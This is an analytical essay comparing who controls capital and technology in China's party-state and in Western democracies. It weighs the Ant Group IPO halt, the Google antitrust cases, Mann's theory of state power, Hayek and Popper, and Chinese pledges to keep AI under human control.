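# Who Controls Technology in China and in the West, and How to Judge Who Is in Charge of a Large State

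## The question and the two systems it compares

Political scientists and economists have long asked who decides which technologies a society builds, who pays for them and who can stop them. One view is that China's party-state keeps people in control of capital and technology, while Western countries have left these decisions to markets and competition. In the party-state, the Communist Party appoints and directs the officials of government, courts, state banks and state firms. Some critics of this view think people keep more control where many independent bodies share power, as in the United States. Others think nobody is in charge in either country.

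The first view draws much of its appeal from the treatment of platform companies, firms whose online services connect many users, sellers or workers. On 3 November 2020 the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the share sale of Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised about $35 billion, more than any before it. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* (2020) states that regulators had called in the company's controller, chairman and chief executive, that the regulatory environment for financial technology had changed, and that Ant might no longer qualify for listing.

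American cases against such companies take years. In October 2020 the first Trump administration and eleven state attorneys general sued Google for illegally protecting its monopoly in internet search. According to Vaheesan's *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026), a federal judge ruled against the company in August 2024 but in September 2025 declined to ban the payments that make Google the default search engine on other firms' devices. Both sides appealed and, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the suit began.

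Hackett (2020), in *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial’s record-setting IPO*, thought the halt to Ant's share sale had removed any doubt about "who calls the shots in China". Investors wanted the shares and Ant's founder Jack Ma, Asia's richest man, wanted to sell them, but officials stopped the sale. Wang (2025), in *Empire of Engineers*, says that no American president has so much power to overturn the lives of the rich.

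The two cases are not quite alike, though. The Shanghai exchange withheld permission for something that had not yet happened, while the American government had to prove that an established company had broken the law and then persuade a judge to change its business. American securities regulators can also hold up a share sale if they find its disclosures defective. The systems differ in that American regulators need grounds that will survive in court, whereas Wang notes that Chinese citizens have only limited scope to challenge government actions and cannot sue the Communist Party.

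### Three claims in one

Concluding from the Ant case that "people are in charge in China" requires three separate claims: that the state can override markets, that it achieves what it intends when it does so, and that this amounts to human agency.

The Ant case and the wider campaign against technology companies that followed are good evidence that the state can override markets. Wang recalls how astonished founders and investors were that Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, could erase a trillion dollars of company value in a few months.

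Whether the state achieves what it intends is harder to establish, because an order can stop one thing without producing another. A state's ability to turn a decision about technology or markets into the intended result is called steering capacity. In 2021 the Chinese government, uneasy about property developers' debts, forced many of them into distress. Wang argues that this set off a long slump in home buyers' confidence. The leadership also expected to shift the country's efforts from consumer internet services to semiconductors and aviation, and on Wang's account it took years to appreciate how badly it had frightened entrepreneurs and investors. Wang writes as an observer who spent six years in the country, and the pandemic struck the economy in the same period, so these examples do not measure the damage, but they are a reason not to assume that a policy succeeded because people obeyed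 it.

Human agency over technology is the ability of people, alone or through institutions, to decide which technologies a society builds and uses, and to change course later. The definition doesn't specify how many people must share in the decision, and much of the disagreement depends on that. A state that can override markets and get its way already has human agency if the will of a small leadership is enough, but much more has to be shown if the people who live with a technology must have some say in it. The same difficulty comes up in the newsletter where Hackett drew his conclusion about Ant. He observed that human beings design artificial intelligence tools and decide when to use them. He then quoted Meredith Whittaker, a researcher at New York University who had worked at Google, on whether to let algorithms make important decisions: "Who should get to answer this question, and on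 what basis?"

People make decisions in both systems. Officials stopped Ant, and Google executives paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to make Google the default search engine in Safari. The claim that the West has handed its decisions to markets must therefore mean that market pressure left people in firms no workable alternative. Vaheesan offers a possible example, drawn from the media scholar Matthew Crain. Google at first refused to sell advertising based on tracking people across the web, but changed its mind after its shares went on public sale in 2004 and Wall Street pressed it for new revenue. Google's founders held shares with extra votes, so how far investors forced the change is open to argument.

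The evidence on the second half of the definition, the ability to change course, is also mixed. Wang says China's leaders can change direction without slowing down because few people take part in politics and few can object. But they kept their zero-Covid policy of mass confinement long after Wang thinks they should have stopped, and the lack of objectors is plausibly part of the reason.

### Two kinds of state power

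A distinction from sociology helps separate a state's power to override a market from its ability to achieve a purpose. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) argued that people mean two different things when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a state's leaders can take without regularly negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

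Mann uses the example of the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have her wish granted if the person is at hand. Many historical rulers had nearly unlimited power of this kind but very little of the other, because subjects were hard to reach once they were out of the ruler's sight. A modern government can tax incomes at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and can enforce its will almost anywhere within the day. Since either kind of power can be high or low, Mann identified four types of state.

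| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Mann chose the word "bureaucratic" with some hesitation. A bureaucracy can organise a great deal but does not set its own goals. In a capitalist democracy, those goals come largely from groups outside the state, such as voters, the people who finance politicians, and whoever can invoke the law. Such a state has a lot of power over individuals and weak groups but little power over dominant ones. The American government fits this description fairly well. It can find and tax almost any resident, but it cannot restructure Google's business without years of argument.

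China's treatment of Ant shows despotic power in Mann's sense, but its infrastructural power may not be equally high. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some ability to reach into society in exchange for the freedom to command it, since neither mobilised its people for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This is a single, tentative comparison from wartime, but it is enough to show that a sudden, unopposed order does not prove the state can also secure the cooperation it needs afterwards.

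High infrastructural power does not guarantee steering capacity, because a state can carry out a decision everywhere and still get a result it did not want. From 1980 the Chinese government limited families to one child through campaigns of mass sterilisation and abortion, reaching further into private life than most states ever have. Wang now considers the policy one cause of the country's accelerating demographic decline.

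### Who formally decides in China

In China, the Party ranks above the government in formal authority. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes the Party's structure. The Party has 100.3 million members, about 7 per cent of the population. A Central Committee of 205 sits above them and meets in full at least once a year. About two dozen of its members make up the Political Bureau, or Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body. The seven also run the other main institutions. Xi, who ranks first, chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. The second-ranking member heads the government as premier, the third heads the legislature, and the seventh leads the commission that investigates Party members for corruption and other breaches of discipline.

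The Party controls these institutions largely by controlling careers. Its Organization Department recruits and trains officials and assigns them to posts across the party-state. Delegates to the legislature, the National People's Congress, come from Party candidate lists, and a Party commission oversees the work of the Supreme People's Court. The Party also controls removals. Between October 2022 and April 2026, the Central Committee expelled twelve of its own members. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that by October 2026 purges had left only one general alongside Xi on the military commission.

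The most important recent change in finance and technology concerns the Party's central commissions, small bodies of senior leaders that settle policy across several ministries. The leadership created two new ones in March 2023, and CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, a Georgetown University translation of the official text, describes their powers. The Central Financial Commission replaced a government body. It designs overall financial policy and supervises how officials carry it out. The Central Science and Technology Commission decides the country's strategic research tasks and major projects and coordinates its national laboratories, and the Ministry of Science and Technology carries out its decisions. In the 2000s most reforms took place inside the government, which the leadership then regarded as responsible for the economy. The political scientist Dali Yang, quoted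 in the South China Morning Post's *China’s latest reforms strengthen Communist Party control over finance, science and tech*, says the newer aim is to put fundamental issues directly in the Party's hands.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this power is Xi's own. The Party has never published a full list of its commissions. Hope, Johnson and colleagues, in *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations*, use an unofficial list of ten, five of them headed by Xi, and stress that no outside body oversees them. In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed new rules for the commissions. The state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), reported that the commissions were warned not to take over the functions of others. Hope and colleagues thought this could mean either that Xi was tightening the machinery or that colleagues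 were restraining him, and they add that outsiders have a poor record of judging such things as they happen. Sixteen months later ABC News still described a fourth term for Xi as widely expected, which fits the restraint reading less well.

The State Council, the government's cabinet, ranks below the commissions. It has 21 ministries, three commissions of ministerial rank, the central bank and an audit office. The provinces, cities, counties and towns are below it. Each level has a Party leader and a lower-ranking government leader, so a provincial Party secretary outranks the governor. Much of the daily work of governing happens at these levels. According to the Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, provincial governments play an important role in this work, and national leaders tend to have risen through provincial and municipal posts, where they built their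 connections. The 2023 plan emphasized central leadership but also required provincial Party committees to set up their own science and technology bodies "according to local conditions".

The Party has an official answer to the question of who can overrule the people at the top. In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Central Committee names two safeguards against decline: the people's oversight of government and the Party's "self-reform". Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, finds little in Chinese society that could perform the oversight. Personal freedoms grew enormously with the private economy, but the authorities control the media and universities and have consistently refused to allow independent organising. People do resist in smaller ways. Wang mentions foot-dragging, feigned ignorance and arguing back, which can weaken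 an order but can't remove the person who gave it.

### Who formally decides in the United States and Europe

American government has no counterpart to the Standing Committee. Congress passes laws and controls public spending. The president can veto a law, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The president also directs the executive departments and nominates federal judges. Once the Senate confirms them, the judges normally serve for life and can rule against the government that chose them. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce particular laws. Each of the fifty states has its own legislature, courts and attorney general, who can sue a company whether or not the federal government does.

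A second case against Google, over the tools that websites use to sell advertising space, shows how many people and institutions can be involved in a single decision. The Biden administration and eight states filed it in January 2023. Judge Leonie Brinkema found against Google in April 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, and his Justice Department continued the case. In September 2026 Brinkema refused to break the company up and instead ordered it to share data and make its products work with those of rivals. The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief. Vaheesan, whose institute had filed briefs on the government's side, called it a whimper. Both have a stake in how the ruling is described, but the government did not get the breakup it had asked for. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal agencies have won none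 of their three attempts to break up large technology companies. In the search case, the states are still seeking a ban on payments for default placement, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

Most decisions about technology never reach any of these bodies. Companies choose what to build, and investors choose which companies to fund, often through capital markets, where firms raise money by selling shares or bonds instead of borrowing from banks. Google's payment to Apple, made under a private contract, determined which search engine millions of people would see first. Chinese companies also make such choices every day. The two systems differ in how easily someone outside the company can reverse these choices and in how many others can block the attempt.

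In the European Union, the executive, called the European Commission, proposes laws, which a directly elected parliament and the ministers of the member states then amend and adopt. The Commission can also rule that a company has broken competition law and fine it without first winning a court case, although the company can appeal to the EU's judges. This gives the Commission more direct power over platform companies than the Justice Department has. It has much less power over money, because national governments still control taxation and most public spending.

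## The case that China keeps capital and technology under human direction

The people who make this case accept that China uses markets. They think the Party lets investors and companies work for profit, decides how far they may go, and stops them when they go further. The argument below combines speeches by Party leaders with the writing of Liao, a commentator whose newsletter on Chinese governance explains the idea to outsiders at length.

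1. Capital is profit-driven by nature. If nobody restrains its owners, they put it where returns are highest, whether or not other people want the result.
2. Large holdings of capital bring power as well as wealth. Whoever controls data, payments or housing finance can bend public policy and shape how everyone else lives.
3. Only an authority that does not depend on capital can overrule its owners. Officials who need investors' support to stay in office will hesitate to stop them.
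4. The Communist Party is such an authority. It broke the political power of China's capitalists in the 1950s and has kept the final say over the country's development ever since.
5. The Party has used this authority, most visibly against platform companies, property developers and private tutoring firms.
6. Chinese people therefore still choose, through the Party, what capital and technology are for. Where investors have captured the state, people have lost that choice.

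Liao concludes that "the state does not eliminate capital, and capital does not organize the state". The further claim that the people are choosing comes from the Party, which says it acts for them. Liao contrasts China with the United States, arguing that the American state once directed capital through infrastructure, wartime mobilisation and industrial policy, but that capital now directs the state in more and more areas.

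### From abolition to "traffic lights"

Much of the evidence for the Party's independence is historical. According to Liao, the Party let private manufacturers and merchants carry on after 1949 because the country was emerging from war and needed their skills and networks. It then absorbed their firms into the socialist economy, and from 1956 state planners organised production directly. The planners built heavy industry and trained engineers, but they could not keep track of what firms and households needed, and managers had little reason to improve. After 1978 the Party brought private capital back to solve those problems. According to figures Liao cites, private firms now account for more than 60 per cent of GDP and more than 80 per cent of urban jobs.

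China's leaders were able to abolish the capitalist class in the 1950s and later allow a new one to form. This is strong evidence that they did not owe their positions to capitalists in the 1950s, but weaker evidence about today, when officials rely on private firms for most of the country's jobs.

Xi set out the theory behind the present policy in *Key Issues in the New Development Stage* (Xi, 2023), a speech he gave to officials in December 2021. He said that Marx and Engels had not imagined a market economy under socialism, and that Lenin and Stalin had met no great problems with capital because they ran planned economies, so the Party had to work out its own approach. He blamed inexperience and weak regulation for the "disorderly expansion" of capital in recent years, and complained of monopolies, exorbitant profits and speculation. He proposed "traffic lights" for investors to stop capital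 of any type from running out of control, but added that curbing capital did not mean denying its worth. Liao interprets a green light as encouragement to invest in areas such as advanced manufacturing, and a red light as a ban on endangering financial stability, data security or fair competition.

Four months later, Xi told the Politburo more bluntly that unconstrained capital would do immeasurable damage to the economy and society, and that the Party had to ensure that capital always served the people and the country (*Guide and Regulate the Capital Market*, 2023). In the same speech, he asked officials to invigorate private capital and attract more from abroad.

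He also said that capital must operate within the law. The Party's official newspaper, the People's Daily, set a broader test. Its editorial writers wanted the traffic lights to ensure that businesses "obey the leadership of the party", according to Caixin's *Businesses Should Abide by ‘Traffic Lights’ in Capital Expansion, People’s Daily Says* (2022). A founder can fail that test without breaking any law, and its requirements are much harder to know in advance than the law's.

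The leadership also decides for itself what serving the people means. In the speech where he promised to restrain financial magnates, Xi ruled out "welfarism", saying that populist governments elsewhere had pampered lazy people until the cost became too heavy. He may be right about the cost, but he didn't describe any way for citizens to choose otherwise.

### The Party's account of Western finance

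The office of the Party's Central Financial Commission drew the contrast with the West in *Unswervingly Follow the Path of Financial Development with Chinese Characteristics* (2023), published in the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi. The office credited Western banks, capital markets and venture capital with financing three industrial revolutions. But it said that financial capital under capitalism had also proved monopolistic, predatory and fragile, had caused huge disparities in wealth and had repeatedly set off crises.

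The officials listed eight principles for China's alternative. The first, which they called its most essential characteristic, is the Party leadership's centralised control of financial work. Other principles require finance to put people at the centre, guard against risk and serve the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and services rather than trading in assets. The officials wanted markets to play the decisive role in allocating resources, but the Party would set the system's purpose and limits.

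In *China lays out contrasting vision for financial system, rejects ‘predatory’ Western outlook*, Ji quotes Wang Zichen and Jia Yuxuan, two researchers at a Beijing think tank, who wrote that Western financial institutions aim first at profit and shareholder returns, while Chinese ones aim first at carrying out the tasks the Party assigns. This is probably the clearest version of the claim that the West has handed its decisions to markets. Shareholders can replace a Western bank executive who neglects returns, so the goal is fixed before the executive arrives, whereas people in the Party set a Chinese banker's goal and can change it.

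The commission's officials cited the absence of a systemic financial crisis in China since 2012 as evidence that their system works, and they credited Xi's foresight. But in December 2021 Xi himself had listed clandestine borrowing by local governments, fraud by large shareholders and serious negligence in supervision among the causes of China's financial risks. A country can avoid a crisis for eleven years because its leaders manage risk well or because its losses have not yet been realized, and the property slump was already two years old when the officials' article appeared.

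### "Always under human control"

Chinese leaders now talk about artificial intelligence in similar terms. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that in January Xi compared AI to the steam engine and electricity and warned senior officials not to let it "spiral out of control". In March a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all weapon systems using AI must stay under human control. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He therefore also had a reason to embarrass a rival. On 15 July Qiushi published a commentary by Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans").

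Two days later Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI should be a trusted tool for humanity, and that governments should use laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it under human control at all times (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also called for constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

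Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. It can mean that people can govern what a machine does, that the Party controls what it produces, that the system is secure against hackers, or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. She inferred a wider concern with preserving human judgement and power from an essay published in the Party's leading theory journal just before the speech. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the same forum that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrates on their applications. Xi has now made the pledge explicit, but officials could fulfil it without giving anyone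 outside the state a say.

### Engineers and lawyers

Dan Wang does not share the Party's politics, but his book *Breakneck* (2025), from which *Empire of Engineers* is an extract, supports the argument. Wang calls China an "engineering state", whose leaders build at great speed and treat social problems as exercises in mathematics. He calls the United States a "lawyerly society", whose elite excels at blocking projects, both good and bad. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee had trained as engineers, and the general secretary, Hu Jintao, had spent a decade building dams. Since 1980 China has built highways totaling twice the length of the American system and a high-speed rail network twenty times as extensive as Japan's.

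Wang credits China's engineers with running functional cities and spreading material benefits fairly widely, but he faults them for piling up debt and treating people as aggregates. He thinks the United States protects individuals and tolerates many centres of power but has lost much of its ability to build. He wants Americans to recover that ability and says that China "needs lawyers", meaning that people should be able to refuse the state's plans for their bodies, speech and minds.

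He also denies that the Party governs as a party of the left. It taxes lightly, provides a meagre safety net and detains union organisers. If he is right, a government can be strong enough to humble billionaires and still leave workers with little protection from their employers.

The weakest part of Wang's framework is its use of leaders' professions to explain China's speed. *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, a review in Made in China Journal, cites a count by Jonathon Sine in which engineers fell from 70 per cent of the Politburo in 2002 to 20 per cent in 2017, then recovered to 33 per cent in 2022. The review favours an institutional explanation, in which local officials are rewarded for growth, can assemble land quickly and borrow through state-backed lenders, and face few lawsuits from the people they displace. Americans built railways in the 1860s in a comparable way,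 with land grants, political bargains and brute force, and added most of the legal safeguards later. The institutional explanation fits the Politburo figures better than Wang's. It also suggests that China's speed owes less to far-sighted people at the top than to thousands of local officials responding to rewards.

### Wang's change of mind about AI

Wang revised one of his forecasts in *America and China*, an essay published on 12 November 2026 in Freedom Frequency, a publication of Stanford's Hoover Institution. He used to think that China, the engineering state, was better placed to win in AI in the long run. American export controls had left it short of advanced chips, but if it could solve that problem, it would have almost every other advantage. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generation since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, and it has more researchers.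 In a Stanford survey, 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

Wang has become more doubtful over the past year. American companies have about seven times as much computing capacity, and the gap is widening. The Chinese government restricts purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants laboratories to buy domestic ones, which he expects will take at least another decade to come close to the best American chips. The heads of laboratories such as DeepSeek cannot forget what the state did to Jack Ma, and they work in a weak economy, with high unemployment and a main share index that has fallen 12 per cent so far this year.

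A country can fall behind and still decide how to use the technology it has. Wang's reasons are still a problem for the argument, because some of them are the government's own doing. Its officials had the power to tell laboratories which chips to buy and to frighten entrepreneurs, and according to Wang, both now hold back an industry that they want to lead the world. A defender could reply that relying on American chips is itself a loss of control, and that independence is worth a slower start. That is a reasonable answer about chips, but it does not explain why anyone would want founders to be frightened.

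### Innovation without political freedom

Many scholars once thought that a government with this much control would have little advanced technology to direct. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma" in which an authoritarian ruler must either keep tight control and stifle innovation or relax control and risk being overthrown. His view was reasonable because autocrats tend to spend money on their supporters, corrupt officials steal from education and research budgets, rulers seize private assets, and censors break up the networks through which ideas travel.

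Lind (2025) argues in *How China achieved innovation without freedom* that China's leaders got round the dilemma through "smart authoritarianism", which they learned partly from Singapore. They kept firm political control but opened selected parts of the economy, invested heavily in universities and let scientists and businesspeople join international networks. Lind adds in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) that censors often delay access to unwelcome information or bury it under other material instead of banning it outright. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Japan, Germany and France. It has more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity to manufacture solar equipment, and one Chinese company, DJI, sells more than 70 per cent of commercial drones.

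These results refute the belief that political control necessarily prevents innovation, but they do not show that control helps. Several of the causes Lind identifies, such as foreign investment and freedom to travel, involved the Party relaxing its control, and she says that autocracies are no better equipped to innovate than democracies.

She also explains the campaign against technology companies differently from the Party. In her account, smart authoritarians balance growth against the regime's survival, so they tighten control at some times and relax it at others, as the Chinese government has done with technology companies since 2023. This explanation is hard to disprove because it covers both tightening and loosening, but it accounts for everything Liao describes without assuming that the Party acts on the people's behalf.

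### What the argument most depends on

The argument depends on the Party being independent of the capital it supervises, and Xi's own speeches give reasons to doubt that it is. In 2021 he named collusion between officials and businesspeople as a cause of financial risk, and in 2022 he called for punishing the corruption behind platform monopolies. Officials can also come to depend on investors without taking bribes. According to Liao, the property business had begun by 2012 to tie together local government budgets, household wealth and the financial system, which gave local officials a strong interest in keeping developers from failing. The leaders in Beijing may therefore be more independent of capital than the officials who carry out their orders.

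The case also needs a link between the Party's choices and those of the population. Lind offers some evidence of one, citing the political scientist Jessica Teets, who found that the civic groups the Party permits help it identify social problems and negotiate reforms. A leadership that wants to survive has good reason to listen to these groups, but it can stop when it chooses.

The most disputable word in the argument may be "only". A federal judge appointed for life does not depend on Google's investors either. Defenders of the Chinese system have to explain why many such people, each holding part of the power, could not restrain capital as well as one party that holds nearly all of it.

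## The case that dispersed power preserves more human agency

Liberals and democrats think people keep more control over their society when many of them hold part of the power. They accept that such a society will often be slow, but think delay usually means somebody is exercising agency by using a right to object, even if that frustrates others. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that citizens know things their rulers cannot know. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that they need a way to dismiss rulers who do harm. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, an economist and a political scientist, have tried to explain how ordinary people get and keep the ability to refuse.

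### What a planner cannot know

In the 1930s some socialist economists believed that a central board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that everyone who decides how to use a machine or a day's work is already planning. The dispute was whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan separately, and he thought the answer depended on the kind of knowledge planning required.

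Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, but economic decisions also depend on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Statisticians lose this knowledge when they compile totals, because they have to treat items that differ in place and quality as identical. A planner therefore has to leave many decisions to what Hayek called the "man on the spot".

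That man still needs to know what people elsewhere want, and Hayek thought prices could give him enough of that information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin and other firms make more of the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although nobody has given an order and hardly any of them know the cause.

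In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), Popper wrote that it is "easy to centralize power but impossible to centralize all the knowledge" needed to use it wisely. He saw a political danger in this, because he expected that planners who could not find out what individuals wanted would use education and propaganda to make them want the same things.

China's leaders accepted much of Hayek's argument when they brought private firms back after 1978. Critics still dispute their claim to know which industries deserve capital and how people will react when officials intervene. Backing semiconductors may depend mostly on the scientific knowledge that Hayek thought experts could have. Predicting how entrepreneurs would respond to the campaign against technology companies required knowledge of particular circumstances, and according to Wang, the leadership lacked it.

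*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts a good reply to Hayek from the economist Oskar Lange, who proposed that planners could set prices by trial and error, changing them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. It also cites later economists who argue that markets use scattered knowledge well only with suitable institutions and competition. A monopolist's prices reflect its power as well as scarcity, so Hayek's argument gives little support to a government that leaves monopolies alone.

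### If a computer could know it

Artificial intelligence may weaken the argument from knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a business with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. While only the manager can know her neighbourhood's tastes, she should also own the ovens, because she will work harder to learn those tastes if she can profit from them without headquarters. Once software can record what she knows, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and can coordinate the cafés. With two managers, central ownership is sure to produce more if

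λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times as productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of her effort's value that she could get alone. If she could get half, coordination has to make her effort more than 2.5 times as productive.

A headquarters may also have more information than it can use. If there are N similar cafés and it can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

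λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at one half, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs λ to exceed about 15. If AI lets it follow all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.5.

Some companies centralised such decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock.

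A company has a fairly clear goal, though, and its customers can shop elsewhere. A government with perfect information would still have to decide whose wishes to satisfy. The model also assumes that headquarters and managers agree on an arrangement and divide the proceeds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power. Their work weakens the claim that dispersed decisions are more efficient, but gives people who fear concentrated power another reason to worry, in America as much as in China.

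### Removing bad rulers

Popper's argument would hold even if rulers knew everything. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (Popper, 1988), he wanted philosophers to ask how people could get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, instead of who should rule, as they had since Plato. He thought the best method anyone had found was letting a majority vote the government out.

He thought people who had lived under a government's policies were at least somewhat qualified to judge them, though he did not think majorities were usually right. He quoted Pericles of Athens, who said that only a few may originate a policy but everyone can judge it. Experts can therefore design technology policy without taking agency from the public, provided the public can later dismiss those responsible.

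Popper also argued that even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility, so his objection would apply to the Communist Party even if it ruled well. Philosophers who define freedom as non-domination, the absence of anyone's unchecked power over you, reach a similar conclusion. China's leaders do abandon policies, as they eventually did with zero-Covid and the one-child limit, but the people living under those policies had no regular means of ending them sooner.

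Popper supports slow government less than he may seem to. He opposed proportional representation because it produces coalitions in which small parties have too much influence and every party can blame the others. He wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on a government that had been free to act. American voters angry that Google has not been broken up would struggle to pass such a judgment, because no single government was responsible for the outcome.

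Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* raises the further objection that voters may remove rulers who believe in democracy. Popper insisted that no majority, however large, may abolish the rule of law. Enforcing that limit requires someone who can overrule the winners of an election, so his system still needs a few vetoes.

### A strong state and a strong society

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty can fail when the state is too weak to protect people from their neighbours and from restrictive customs, or so strong that nothing protects them from the state itself. In Prospect's *James Robinson*, Robinson cites China as a country where the state dominates society, and Yemen and Lebanon as countries where society dominates the state. Liberty survives in the corridor between these extremes, where the government becomes more capable and citizens become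 better at controlling it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass*.

Their theory does not favour small government. In getAbstract's *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth*, one of them says that Hayek expected the growth of the European state to end liberty, but that it did not because people began to watch their governments more closely. In Mann's terms, the corridor combines high infrastructural power with low despotic power.

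Wang's own history of the one-child policy is strong evidence that being able to refuse is valuable. According to The Sling's *On the Optimal Ratio of Engineers to Lawyers*, a review of *Breakneck*, he writes that only the engineering state could have carried out the policy. The government had officials everywhere to enforce it, and China had too little civil society to fight for legal protection against it.

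The corridor theory explains who can refuse an order better than it explains why despotism lasts or which countries get rich. In *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu told MIT News that despotism reinforces itself and that China has had 2,500 years of it, but Taiwan shares much of that history and became a democracy within a few decades. Bequelin notes that Acemoglu and Robinson also expect an overpowerful state to discourage enterprise and innovation, yet by his figures China's economy grew roughly a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s.

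### Law as part of American capitalism

Wang treats American law largely as an obstacle to building. The law professors Milhaupt and Zhang (2025) answered him in September 2025 in *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise*, on the commentary site Project Syndicate. They argue that law gives companies and officials a degree of predictability that they need. An investor who has some idea what the government may do to a factory can put money into it even if it will take ten years to pay for itself.

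Milhaupt and Zhang illustrate the point with deals that the second Trump administration made that summer. The government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, eleven days after its chief executive met the president. It also agreed to ease export restrictions on two other chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, in return for a share of their revenue, although a 2018 law forbids charging fees for export licences. Congress had approved none of these deals. Milhaupt and Zhang fear that firms expecting favours will take reckless risks, that capital will go to politically connected projects, and that investors will stay away if politicians can sacrifice their returns.

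They also recall that Americans worried about their lawyers in the 1980s, when Japan seemed to be overtaking the United States, which then outgrew Japan by a wide margin. So a country can prosper with a huge legal industry, but that doesn't mean the lawyers helped. The argument about predictability is better, and it also applies to China, where Jack Ma's treatment left other founders wary.

No one had challenged the deals in court when Milhaupt and Zhang wrote, and they thought large companies were too intimidated to object. If so, the companies' legal right to refuse was of little use to them.

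### Five small businesses and a president

Some smaller companies were less timid. In 2025 Trump used a 1977 emergency law to tax imports from almost every country. In April he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and to 125 per cent the next day. Five small businesses and twelve states sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, with two of his appointees in the majority, that the law gave him no power to impose tariffs.

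One of them, Neil Gorsuch, used his opinion to defend slow lawmaking. He admitted that legislating is hard, but said that it draws on the "combined wisdom" of elected representatives rather than the wisdom of "one faction or man". Laws that need broad support also tend to last, so ordinary people can plan their lives around them. This resembles Hayek's argument about knowledge, applied to a legislature instead of a market.

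The president only partly retreated. Four days after the ruling, his administration began collecting a 10 per cent tariff under a different law. A trade court found in May that this tariff was also unlawful, but its decision protected only the parties to the case (James 2026, *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*). The government has appealed the decision, and the tariff continued until its legal time limit ran out in July. Anyone who judges the American system by this episode should count both the companies' victory and how easily the president found another way to impose tariffs.

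### Objections and replies

Buyers in a market have influence in proportion to their money. When the price of tin rises, a manufacturer cannot tell whether somebody else needs the metal more or is just richer. In technology, people with capital to invest have far more say over what companies build than people without it. Defenders of markets reply that a government can redistribute income and still let people choose what to buy, and that everyone has one vote. The strength of this reply depends on whether ordinary voters influence policy, which political scientists dispute. Influence would also be unequal under central control, where it would depend more on rank than on wealth.

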